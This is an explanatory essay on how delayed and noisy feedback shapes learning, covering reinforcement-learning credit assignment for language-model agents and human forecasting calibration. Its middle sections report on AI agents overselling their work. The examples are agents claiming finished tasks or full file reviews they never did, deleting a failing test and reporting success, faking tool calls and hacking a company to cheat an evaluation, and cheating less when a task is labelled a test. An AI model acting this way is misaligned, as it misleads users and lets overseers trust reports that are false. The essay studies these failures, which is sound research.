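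This error comes from noise, so it shrinks as results accumulate. If each estimate averages 100 equally noisy results, the highest estimate will be about 0.15 too high. Delay prolongs the error because those results arrive later. Bootstrapping makes it worse, because the learner passes each inflated estimate back to the step before. In a task of ten steps, with ten worthless actions and fresh errors at each step, the learner would overrate its starting position by about 15.4.

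Moore and Healy's students, who combine a noisy impression with what they expected beforehand, would avoid this if their expectations were sound. They would move all ten estimates most of the way back towards 0, moving the highest one the furthest.

Hado van Hasselt proposed a different remedy in 2010. The learner keeps two sets of estimates based on separate experience, picks an action with one set and values it with the other. In the example, the errors in the second set are independent of the choice, so the estimated value averages 0. When the actions differ in value, this method tends to underestimate, because the learner sometimes picks a worse action with the first set. Many later programs for controlling robots train two estimators and use the lower estimate.

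The usual methods for training language models don't use the maximum. Some train a critic, a model that estimates how well the agent will do if it keeps behaving as it does now, mistakes included. Others instead compare the results of several attempts at the same task. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, tested the effect of restoring the maximum. They trained a small language model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The trained agent completed 95.7% of its tasks when they valued each situation by averaging over what the agent had gone on to do from there, and 90.1% when they used the best continuation it had found.

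### Dividing one reward among many steps

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular way to train language-model agents, gives every step in an attempt the same credit, based on the final reward. The agent makes several attempts at a task, and the credit for each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, every step of the successful ones gets +1.73, including pointless detours, while every step of the failed ones gets −0.58, including useful steps.

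The credit each step gets from a final outcome is noisy, but a helpful step turns up more often in successes, so over enough attempts its average credit will be positive. But if a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, the agent needs about 770 attempts with the step and 770 without it before the margin of error falls to the size of the effect. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found throughout that a single final signal becomes less informative as the task gets longer, and that researchers respond by constructing signals for each step.

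Zhu and colleagues do this by merging all the attempts at a task into one map, in which identical situations become a single point. They estimate the chance of success from each point and credit a step according to how much it changed that chance. Suppose the agent succeeds in 20% of the attempts that reach the kitchen, but in 60% of those in which it then opens the fridge. Opening the fridge triples its chance of success, so that step earns credit even in an attempt that fails later. By Bayes' rule, the step is also three times as common among the successful attempts as among all attempts that reach the kitchen, for example 75% compared with 25%.

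Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tell the model that the attempt succeeded, then use the probability it gives each step to measure how much that step mattered. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, train a critic to predict the chance of success after every step. If the prediction starts at 40%, rises to 70%, falls to 30%, and the attempt then fails, the changes are +30, −40 and −30 points. They add up to −40, the difference between the first prediction and the outcome, which counts as 0%. The largest drop came at the second step, which suggests that this step did the most harm.

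These are the success rates that the three papers report on ALFWorld for models with 7 billion parameters:

| Training method | How it credits a step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Same credit for every step | 73–78% |
| Standard critic | Change in predicted reward | 80% |
| Tan and colleagues | Model's own rating in hindsight | 91% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Change in success rate on the merged map | 97% |
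| Liu and colleagues | Change in predicted reward and in predicted success | 97% |

The gains over GRPO are large, but both Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues beat their strongest rival by only about three points on this test. The GRPO figures in the papers differ from each other by more than those three points.

Liu and colleagues also tested how well the standard critic ranked different actions from the same situation, comparing its rankings with the results of continuing from each action. Far from the end of the task, its rankings were little better than chance. Bootstrapping therefore assigned credit least reliably to the decisions furthest from the outcome, where reliable credit was most needed.

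Their own method gives the success predictions more weight when they are reliable. It gives them none if their Brier score is no better than the score from always forecasting the average success rate, as Ann did in the first section. Ben's overconfident predictions would also get no weight, even though they ranked the tasks perfectly.

An agent can also help assign its own credit. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an agent that searches for answers writes summaries of its work and cites the steps that mattered. The training method gives extra credit to cited steps in successful attempts, but removes the extra if failed attempts cited similar steps. Yin and colleagues warn that without this check, an agent could cite everything. On a test of 83 questions, their method beat the strongest alternatives by 8.5 points with a smaller model and 5.6 points with a larger one, or about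 seven and five more correct answers.

### Whether rewards for each step save data

Outcome supervision trains a system on the final result, while process supervision trains it on the quality of each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that a model trained with process supervision was better at picking out correct solutions to maths problems than one trained with outcome supervision. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) asked in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* whether final results contain too little information or existing algorithms fail to use the information they contain.

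Suppose a learner has a record of many past attempts, with the total reward for each, and looks for step rewards that add up to the right totals. Its step rewards can still be wrong if the errors cancel out, for example if it overrates one step by 0.5 and underrates a later one by 0.5. But suppose the learner can reach a junction by route A or B and leave it by route C or D. If the totals for A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D are all correct, any error in A must equal the error in B, and C and D must both have an equal and opposite error. The learner may not know how much credit A deserves compared with C, but it can still pick the best complete route.

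Building on this idea, Jia and colleagues prove that the learner misjudges the value of a policy by at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of past attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of possible reward rules the learner considers, and $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails. $C$ measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often the new policy and the old one end up taking that action in that situation. Doubling the length of the task may therefore require up to eight times as many attempts if $C$ stays the same. That is expensive, but much better than a cost that grows exponentially.

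The result holds only if the true reward rule is among those the learner considers and the current situation contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. It also depends on different attempts passing through the same situations. Suppose the old policy chose at random between two options at each of 30 steps, and the new one always takes the first. If the choices don't affect which situations come up later, $C$ is 2. If each situation includes a record of all earlier choices, $C$ is $2^{30}$, or about a billion. For language models, the situation is usually the whole text so far, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage then largely disappears. Zhu and colleagues' map recovers some of it by merging identical situations that the agent reached in different ways.

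Jia and colleagues also show that the choice of step reward matters. Suppose an agent that chooses at random can go left, where one action always succeeds and the other always fails, or right, where both actions succeed 80% of the time. The best route is to go left and take the action that always succeeds. But if each step's reward is the random agent's chance of success after that step, this route earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while going right earns 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. If the reward is instead the change in that chance, the best route earns −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35, while going right earns 0.15 + 0 = 0.15. Only the second reward favors the best route, which supports methods that credit changes in the chance of success.

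In practice, a learned model usually has to supply the step rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such models can be biased and that agents can learn to exploit them. So process supervision may shorten the delay but make the feedback harder to read.

### When delay does more than slow learning

Joulani and colleagues' queues work without any knowledge of the delays, because the learner can match each result to the decision that produced it. A learner that can't do this must know roughly how long results take. Pike-Burke and colleagues assume that their learner knows this. Li and Pei's agent was certain of the wrong time lag, and can go on making mistakes forever. The factory managers discussed earlier were in a similar position.

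Delay can also bias the results if it depends on the outcome. Suppose half of a firm's projects succeed, and it hears of successes immediately but of failures only after 26 weeks. At one project a week, it will know of 26 successes and 13 failures after a year, an apparent success rate of 67%. After ten years the rate will be 51%, so the error nearly disappears. But if the firm's total number of projects doubles every 26 weeks, it will always know of twice as many successes as failures, and its apparent success rate will stay at 67%. Counting only projects at least 26 weeks old would fix this, provided the firm knows that failures take that long to appear.

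Schlisselberg and colleagues show that a good algorithm can cope with delays that depend on the outcome if the delays follow a stable pattern. In linear bandits, though, the delay penalty is larger because it grows with the square root of the number of features, and no algorithm can avoid this. With 100 features, the penalty of 26 in the earlier example becomes 260.

If the world changes, a learner with low regret may still do worse than it could. Suppose two methods swap success rates every half year, so that one succeeds 60% of the time while the other succeeds 40%. A learner that gets results half a year late and chooses whichever method did better in the latest results will always use the worse one and succeed 40% of the time. An algorithm designed for the adversarial case would eventually do about as well as the best single method, which succeeds 50% of the time. Its regret per decision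 would be close to zero, but someone who anticipated the changes would succeed 60% of the time.

Hidden causes affect self-assessment more than they affect choice. Heidhues and colleagues' overconfident manager delegated less and less because she blamed her team for disappointing output. A bandit algorithm would treat each level of delegation as a separate action, keep trying them all, and find that delegating 10 units produces the most. It would succeed because it compares outputs without assigning credit for them. For the same reason, it would never show that the manager's ability is 4 and not the 6 she believes, and she could take that belief to her next job.

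## The view that training rewards looking successful

The rewards in the last section could be late or noisy, but they depended on what happened. An agent that failed a household chore in ALFWorld earned nothing, however it described the attempt. Much of the work people now give to AI agents has no such test. When an agent rewrites a program or runs an experiment, a person or another model usually grades the work before anyone uses it, often relying partly on the agent's own account. Some researchers think this is why agents describe their work too favourably.

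### How a partial view rewards hiding failures

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard programming task, and two succeed. It admits three of the six failures and reports the other three as successes. The grader catches one of the false reports. Under GRPO, the training method described earlier, each attempt's credit depends on how its reward compares with the group's average.

| | Attempts | Average credit if the grader catches every failure | Average credit if it misses two |
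|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 2 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Failures the agent admits | 3 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Failures the agent reports as successes | 3 | −0.58 | +0.33 |

The grader that misses two failures trains the agent to make more false reports. Even the perfect grader gives the agent no reason to admit a failure, because admitted and hidden failures receive the same reward.

The grading mistakes depend on the agent's report, so the feedback is hard to interpret and more training makes the problem worse, whereas random mistakes would only add noise. Delay matters because users might discover the broken programs within weeks, but the agent has already been rewarded by then.

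A penalty for false reports could fix this, but it works worst where work is hardest to check. If success earns 1, an admitted failure earns 0 and the grader catches a share $d$ of false reports, the penalty must exceed $(1-d)/d$ for admitting failure to earn more on average than a false report. This threshold is 2 for the grader above, but 9 for one that catches only a tenth of false reports. If the second grader also wrongly marked 5% of real successes as false, a penalty of 9 would cut the average reward for real successes from 0.95 to 0.5.

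*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) connects this argument to earlier research on training from human feedback. Lang and colleagues (2024) showed theoretically that such training can inflate evaluators' impression of success when the evaluators see only part of what happened. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that it can make models better at convincing evaluators without making the models correct more often.

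Automated judges can have the same weakness. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, Qwen-AgentWorld, that learned to predict what software tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the scores a judge gave it but didn't make the predictions more accurate. Persuasive wording alone doesn't always work, though. The paper also cites a test in which a fixed persuasive answer, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons.

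Graders can check more of the work, but *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed check will stay effective as agents improve, because training widens the gap between what the check measures and what people want. Agents may be able to game even a check that covers the full record of their actions. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

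### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that grading can encourage false confidence even when the grader knows the right answer. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a guess has about one chance in 365 of earning the point, while admitting ignorance has none. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outscore one that knows just as much but admits when it is unsure.

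Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) reports that nine of ten widely used tests in the paper's table give no credit for "I don't know". It also describes an AI that was asked three times for a person's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, but gave three different wrong dates.

The problem in this case is the scoring rule, so showing the grader more of the work wouldn't help. If the rule deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure. The Brier reward described in the first section also removes the incentive to bluff.

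This argument explains guesses better than it explains false reports of work. An agent does not need to guess whether it has read a file, because its own record shows whether it opened the file.

### Overselling work that is hard to check

In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* how AI agents oversell their work. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and left out or played down what they had skipped.

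In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could be interrupted while running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model's report described the old code as deliberately kept for compatibility. Another time, a setup script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the job was done.

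Greenblatt calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. He compares the models' behaviour to motivated reasoning in people, and doesn't think they are following a deliberate plan.

This is one researcher's experience with particular models, which he pushed close to the limit of their abilities, often unsupervised. He expects the problem to be much rarer when people work closely with an agent on ordinary programming. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less.

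He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts allow for people giving better models harder tasks. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer.

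The problem also occurs in ordinary use, outside Greenblatt's projects, but estimates of how common it is differ widely. Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 37% of the reports, they found at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe overselling in only 1.8% of sessions from the same collection, and in 0.1% of sessions at Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works.

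Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. Yang and colleagues counted even a single unsupported sentence, while Zhang's "severe" cases had to be flagrant or have serious consequences.

### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test that compares what agents say they have read with what they opened. They gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as checking a payments program before release or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. Each job had between 100 and 519 files, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files.

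The test leniently counted a file as read if a single line unique to that file reached the agent or one of its subagents (helpers to which it had delegated part of the work). Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. They misled the user in 80.4% of those runs, or about 55% of all runs.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
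| Left files unread and said so | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, which was true, but it had left 85 of them unopened. Claude Opus 5 did better in one run, reporting to the user that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the unread ones were the main gap in its review.

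Agents that skipped files but claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The jobs differed in difficulty, so the skipped files may not explain the whole gap. But agents reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 2% when they hadn't. The agents that admitted their gaps missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

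Another AI model sorted the incomplete reviews into honest and misleading ones. It judged each review eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them, so inconsistent judging can't explain the result. The choice of jobs matters more. Smyth and colleagues designed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, and used large, scattered sets of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the percentages to agents' work in general.

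### Misjudging and misreporting

An agent can give a false account of its work because it wrongly believes the work is good, or because it says something it doesn't believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) similarly separates accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are true) from honesty (whether its statements match those beliefs). The studies discussed later ask agents to predict their own success, which tests mainly for mistaken beliefs.

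Yang and colleagues describe what looks like a misjudgement, in which an agent made a real attempt at a repair but was too sure that it had worked. A user reported that a program's database tables were missing, and the agent added code that it said would ensure they existed. The same errors came back when the user restarted the program. The user complained, and the agent only then discovered that its code was discarding every instruction for creating the tables, because each one began with a comment.

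Zhang gives an example that looks more like misreporting. An agent that was supposed to convert a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to pass. It mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning, then told the user it had converted the tests. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that can't open a file or web page, so they simulate the outcome and give a confident answer without mentioning the problem.

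The false claims in OverclaimBench also look like misreporting, since the agent's own transcript recorded which files it had opened. But an agent may not consult that record when it writes its report, and Smyth and colleagues' definition of overclaiming doesn't depend on what the agent intended.

Smyth and colleagues also found that agents can misjudge material they have read. They asked a model to approve one faulty proof. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form and so missed the error. It also said it had checked the argument line by line. They suggest that the model may have recognised a standard argument instead of checking the one it was given.

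Greenblatt found that when he asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically answered right away that it hadn't. This suggests that the model could have reported accurately from the start. But the question may have led it to check, so the answer doesn't show that the model was aware of the unfinished work when it wrote its report. Greenblatt himself is unsure whether it was.

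Asking the question may also bias the answer. Greenblatt noticed that when he asked a model to look for issues, it sometimes assumed there must be some. A fairer test would put the same question to agents that had finished their work and count how many wrongly said they hadn't.

Delegation makes the two faults harder to separate, because an agent may believe a subagent's false report and pass it on. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 more reviews, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the rest. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 81% to 94%, but the number of misleading reviews still fell by about a third, from 276 to 183.

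### Rival explanations

Agents might skip files because they run out of space in their context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 declare a task finished just before its window filled up. Opus 4.6, with a window five times as large, left tasks badly incomplete much less often, and he attributes most of that improvement to the larger window.

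However, a lack of room in the context window can't explain most of the OverclaimBench results. Four of the five sets of files would fill at most 27% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, and the fifth set, the proofs, would fill 76%. The smallest set would fill only 3.5%, yet in one run Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of that set's 100 files, claimed to have read the full source code and missed all four defects. A full window also wouldn't explain why an agent doesn't mention that it stopped early.

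Weak instructions better explain some false answers. *Calling the AI bluff*, from the AI services marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, describes a test in which 16 models were asked for details, such as prices and authors, that were missing from web pages. The models made up 71% of the missing details. When told to leave such fields blank and not to guess, they made up 20%. The test was small, with one run per model, but the effect was large.

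On longer tasks, instructions seem to help less. Greenblatt told his agents to be thorough, gave them a checklist and made them promise that they had completed it before they could stop. Sometimes they promised falsely. He estimates that instructions and AI reviewers tailored to each problem solved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one. The reviewers helped, but the agents' write-ups sometimes misled them too. ETH SRI, a research group at ETH Zurich, argues that users shouldn't have to remind agents to check whether their work is necessary, because such reminders require the close supervision that agents are meant to replace.

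Smyth and colleagues also consider an explanation in which no grader was ever fooled. If the training tasks were easy enough, agents may always have done the work they reported. The reward would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and an agent that had learned only to claim completion would have looked fine until the work became tedious. Training would need harder tasks, because a better grader would find no false reports to catch on the existing ones.

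OverclaimBench can't settle which explanation is right, because it tests finished models and not the training that produced them.

### The laboratories' replies

OpenAI has partly accepted that grading is to blame. According to Smyth and colleagues, it said its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing the problem by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. This is more direct evidence of grading's role than OverclaimBench can give, because OpenAI knows how it trained the model.

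The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, yet 94% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. A model that learns to admit that a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it skipped part of a possible one.

Anthropic now measures false claims of completion in the safety reports it publishes with its models. It has also acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Greenblatt had found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less trustworthy than Anthropic's reports led him to expect. He attributes this partly to his unusual projects and partly to Anthropic tuning its models to its own measures. He also points out that a fixed set of test tasks becomes easier as models improve, while overselling is most common on tasks near the limit of what a model can do.

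In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested the Anthropic model on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But peralice's tentative impression, after a couple of days of testing, was that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. If models behave better when they know they are being tested, good results on such tests may be weak evidence that they report ordinary work honestly.

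## Whether prompt, clear outcomes correct people's self-assessment

Most of the explanations so far attribute overconfidence to either the evidence people get or the way they interpret it. Prompt, clear and complete results should reduce overconfidence if the problem is the evidence, but should make little difference if the problem is interpretation.

### Weather forecasters, doctors and tournaments

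Weather forecasters are the usual example of people whose self-assessment is corrected by prompt, clear outcomes. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, examined four years of rain forecasts from Chicago and found that the stated chances closely matched how often it rained. Doctors did far worse in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981), which covered about 1,500 patients with coughs. When the doctors put the chance of pneumonia above 80%, only around one patient in five had it.

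Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, whatever they predicted, while doctors may never hear what became of a patient they sent home. We can't tell how much of the difference between the two groups comes from feedback, because forecasters also state probabilities every day and doctors rarely put a number on a diagnosis. Some of the doctors' high estimates for pneumonia may also reflect caution, since it was rare among their patients and missing a case does more harm than suspecting one wrongly.

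Forecasting tournaments give better evidence. In the Good Judgment Project, which began in 2011, thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events and received Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Don Moore and colleagues found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3 percentage points over three years, and by 1 point among trained forecasters who worked in teams (*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, 2017). Chang and colleagues report that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% (*Developing Expert Political Judgment*, 2016).

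The organisers assigned the training at random, so it probably caused the improvement. They didn't withhold outcomes from anyone, however, and the forecasters were well calibrated from early on. Seeing outcomes may have kept the forecasters from becoming overconfident, but we don't know how they would have done without that feedback.

### An experiment that withheld the outcomes

Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, supplied the missing comparison. They showed people ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country and asked for a forecast of the eleventh. People also stated the chance that their forecast was within 20% of the true figure. Everyone did this for 20 countries. One group saw the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts and nothing after the last ten, while the other group never saw any.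 This is how overconfident the 87 people in the analysis were:

| | First ten countries | Last ten countries |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the first ten outcomes | 24 points | 24 points |
| Saw no outcomes | 29 points | 38 points |

The benefit lasted after the feedback stopped, which suggests that people had learned something and weren't just trying harder while someone checked their answers. But seeing outcomes mainly kept overconfidence from growing. People who saw no outcomes became more confident with practice, although their forecasts didn't improve.

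Even the group with feedback remained badly overconfident. About a quarter of its forecasts came within 20% of the truth, but on average it had put the chance of this at nearly 50%. Its Brier score on the last ten countries was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

A second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, varied how often feedback came. Two feedback reports during the first ten forecasts reduced overconfidence as much as ten reports did, and the average reduction was only four or five points. In both experiments, feedback lowered confidence about equally for countries that were easy to forecast and countries that were hard. People learned that they were wrong more often than they had thought, but they got no better at telling which forecasts were more likely to be wrong.

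In the first experiment, the feedback also halved people's tendency to predict too much inflation, from about 0.4 percentage points to 0.2. But it made their forecasts more erratic, so the average error stayed at 0.88. Niu and Harvey suggest that people saw how much inflation fluctuated and tried to imitate the fluctuations.

Niu and Harvey find a pattern in the mixed results of earlier experiments. Outcomes tend to reduce misplaced confidence when the questions are all of one kind. For example, Winman and Juslin (1993) had people judge which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. Their overconfidence disappeared by the fourth block of 40 questions with feedback, but persisted without it. Outcomes usually make no difference when the questions are unrelated, as in a general-knowledge quiz, where getting a question about a river wrong tells you little about how well you know painters.

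### Truck drivers who knew their mileage

In *Worker overconfidence*, Hoffman and Burks (2020) asked 895 new long-distance truck drivers at an American firm each week to predict how many paid miles they would drive in the next pay week. The firm paid by the mile, so the drivers had good reason to notice the result, which came within two weeks. At first they overestimated by about 500 miles, a quarter of their average mileage. After 100 weeks they still overestimated by 150 to 200 miles.

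Drivers answered only 28% of the weekly questions, and those who did badly may have quit. Neither seems to explain the result, because the pattern was similar among drivers who stayed at least 75 weeks and among those who answered at least once. The drivers also knew their employer would never see their answers, so they had no reason to impress it.

Weekly mileage is noisy, since it depends on traffic, weather and the loads a driver gets. Drivers beat their own forecasts in about a third of weeks, so a single bad week proved little. To find out how quickly they should have learned anyway, Hoffman and Burks fitted a model in which a driver averages her starting belief with her results so far. After $t$ weeks of results, the starting belief should get a weight of

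$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+t\,v},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the weekly noise and $v$ is the variance of true ability among drivers. The noise was 708 miles, but drivers learned as if it were 1,673. The model also estimates that they started out overrating themselves by 674 miles. From these figures, we can work out how much of that error should have remained:

| Weeks of results | If drivers had judged the noise correctly | As they actually learned |
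|---|---|---|
| 0 | 674 miles | 674 miles |
| 20 | 153 miles | 419 miles |
| 100 | 37 miles | 167 miles |

Noise alone would therefore have kept drivers from assessing themselves accurately for months. Most of the error that remained after two years came from drivers treating their results as less informative than they were. The model can't show whether they misunderstood chance or preferred to blame bad weeks on luck.

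At a second firm, Hoffman and Burks randomly offered some of 272 drivers up to $10 or $50 a week for accurate forecasts, but neither offer had a clear effect. The results rule out that the $50 offer eliminated the average error of 250 miles, but not that it halved it. Telling drivers that truckers tend to be overconfident lowered their forecasts somewhat, but the effect seemed to fade.

Showing the drivers their old forecasts next to their results might have helped, but nobody did this, and their employer had little reason to. Drivers who expected more miles were less likely to quit. In a simulation, removing drivers' overconfidence raised their welfare by about 5% but cut the firm's profit per driver from $4,099 to $1,142.

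### Managers who misremembered their rankings

In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023) studied managers at a chain of food and drink shops. Every quarter, the firm ranked all the managers, sent them the full ranking, discussed it with them and based their bonuses on it. In late 2015, the researchers asked 239 managers which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in, and offered about $22 for a correct answer. Of those whose predictions could be compared with the results, 47% had placed themselves too high and 17% too low. This is overplacement, since the managers were judging how they compared with others.

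Rankings are also noisy, so some wrong predictions were unavoidable. A manager in the bottom fifth one quarter had a 43% chance of being there again the next. But if chance alone explained the errors, predictions should be too low about as often as too high, and should improve as managers learn where they usually finish. Accuracy was about the same for managers with under two years' experience (36%) as for those with more (35%).

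The managers also had to recall their rank from a table they had received about two months earlier. Of these managers, 56% remembered a rank more than ten places better than their real one, and 24% remembered one more than ten places worse. The top performers remembered accurately. Managers who remembered their rank as better than it was were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the next quarter, and predictions followed the remembered rank more closely than the real one.

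This resembles the selective forgetting that Zimmermann found among students in Bonn. But a manager who has forgotten her rank may guess it from her opinion of herself, so overconfidence could cause the false memory. The study can't rule this out, because it measured memory and confidence at the same time. The economist Conlon cites later studies that similarly found false memories alongside false expectations about self-control and stock-market returns.

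Finance chiefs show a different error, overprecision, which means giving ranges that are too narrow. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed over 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market by company executives. Each executive gave a range that was supposed to contain the next year's return 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 36% of the time. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed individual finance chiefs over 12 years. After a return fell outside their range, they gave wider ranges, but these were still far too narrow. Memory is a less likely explanation here, since the misses did affect their later answers. They seem to have started out so confident that each miss changed their ranges too little.

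### Quizzes with honest but noisy feedback

In real jobs, researchers have to estimate how noisy the feedback is. Grossman and Owens (2011), in *An Unlucky Feeling*, controlled it. Students took a quiz of ten logic questions and then received their score plus a random whole number from −2 to 2. They knew that each of the five numbers was equally likely. Other students took the same quizzes but estimated the score of a random participant, about whom they received the same kind of feedback. Everyone then repeated the procedure with a second quiz. On average, their estimates were too high by this many questions:

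| | Own score | Someone else's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the quiz | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| After the quiz | 1.14 | −0.23 |
| After the feedback | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Most students used the feedback about as well as they could have. Suppose a student thinks she is equally likely to have scored 7 or 8, and the feedback she receives is a 6, which means her true score is between 4 and 8. She would be just as likely to get that feedback with a 7 as with an 8, so she has no reason to change her mind, even if she really scored 5. The students remained overconfident after the feedback mainly because they had started out overconfident.

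Twelve of the 90 estimates that students made of their own scores were impossibly high, given the feedback they then received. These students had scored 3.25 on average but estimated 6.43. According to the feedback, their average score could be at most 4.42, but they lowered their estimates only to an average of 4.75, so at least some of them still believed they had scored higher than was possible.

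The more lasting problem appeared on the second quiz, where students overestimated their own scores by 1.18 questions beforehand and 1.08 afterward, almost as if they had never taken the first. Those who judged other people's scores stayed accurate. They had all learned how hard the quizzes were, but they didn't apply this to themselves. Moore and Healy's account, in which a sensible person combines a noisy impression with a reasonable expectation, can't easily explain this. The average score was about five out of ten, so the quizzes were neither very hard nor very easy, and the students' expectations should have come down after the first one.

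Even immediate, noise-free feedback can leave people overconfident. Park (2021), in *The Evolution of Cognitive Biases in Human Learning*, describes experiments by Sanchez and Dunning in which people diagnosed 60 patients with made-up diseases and learned after each one whether they were right. Their confidence rose, dipped and rose again, and they became increasingly overconfident, even when accuracy earned them money. Confidence followed nearly the same path in every version of the experiment, although people did better in some than in others. They seem to have judged themselves largely by how much they had practiced.

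People can also get clear results on tasks that are a poor guide to the ones they face next. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2015) had 410 people solve nine rounds of easy anagrams. Those who passed could take €10 or go on to a harder level. Failing that level paid €4, while passing it paid €14 and let them try a final level worth €26. Going on was worthwhile only for people with at least a 27% chance of passing the next level, even if they were certain to pass the final one. Of the slowest third of players, about 55 went on and five passed. Some may have gone on for fun, but they had learned little from nine easy rounds about how well they would do on harder anagrams.

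### When outcomes take years

Political forecasters often learn outcomes too late to get the benefits of prompt feedback. For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) collected predictions from 284 experts over about two decades. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about a quarter of the time. Experts whose predictions failed often said that they had nearly been right, or that the event was still on its way. They could make the second excuse when a prediction had no deadline, because the event might still happen later.

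*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) checked forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Expertise can therefore help with forecasts decades ahead, but the experts could hardly have known in advance which kind of question they were good at.

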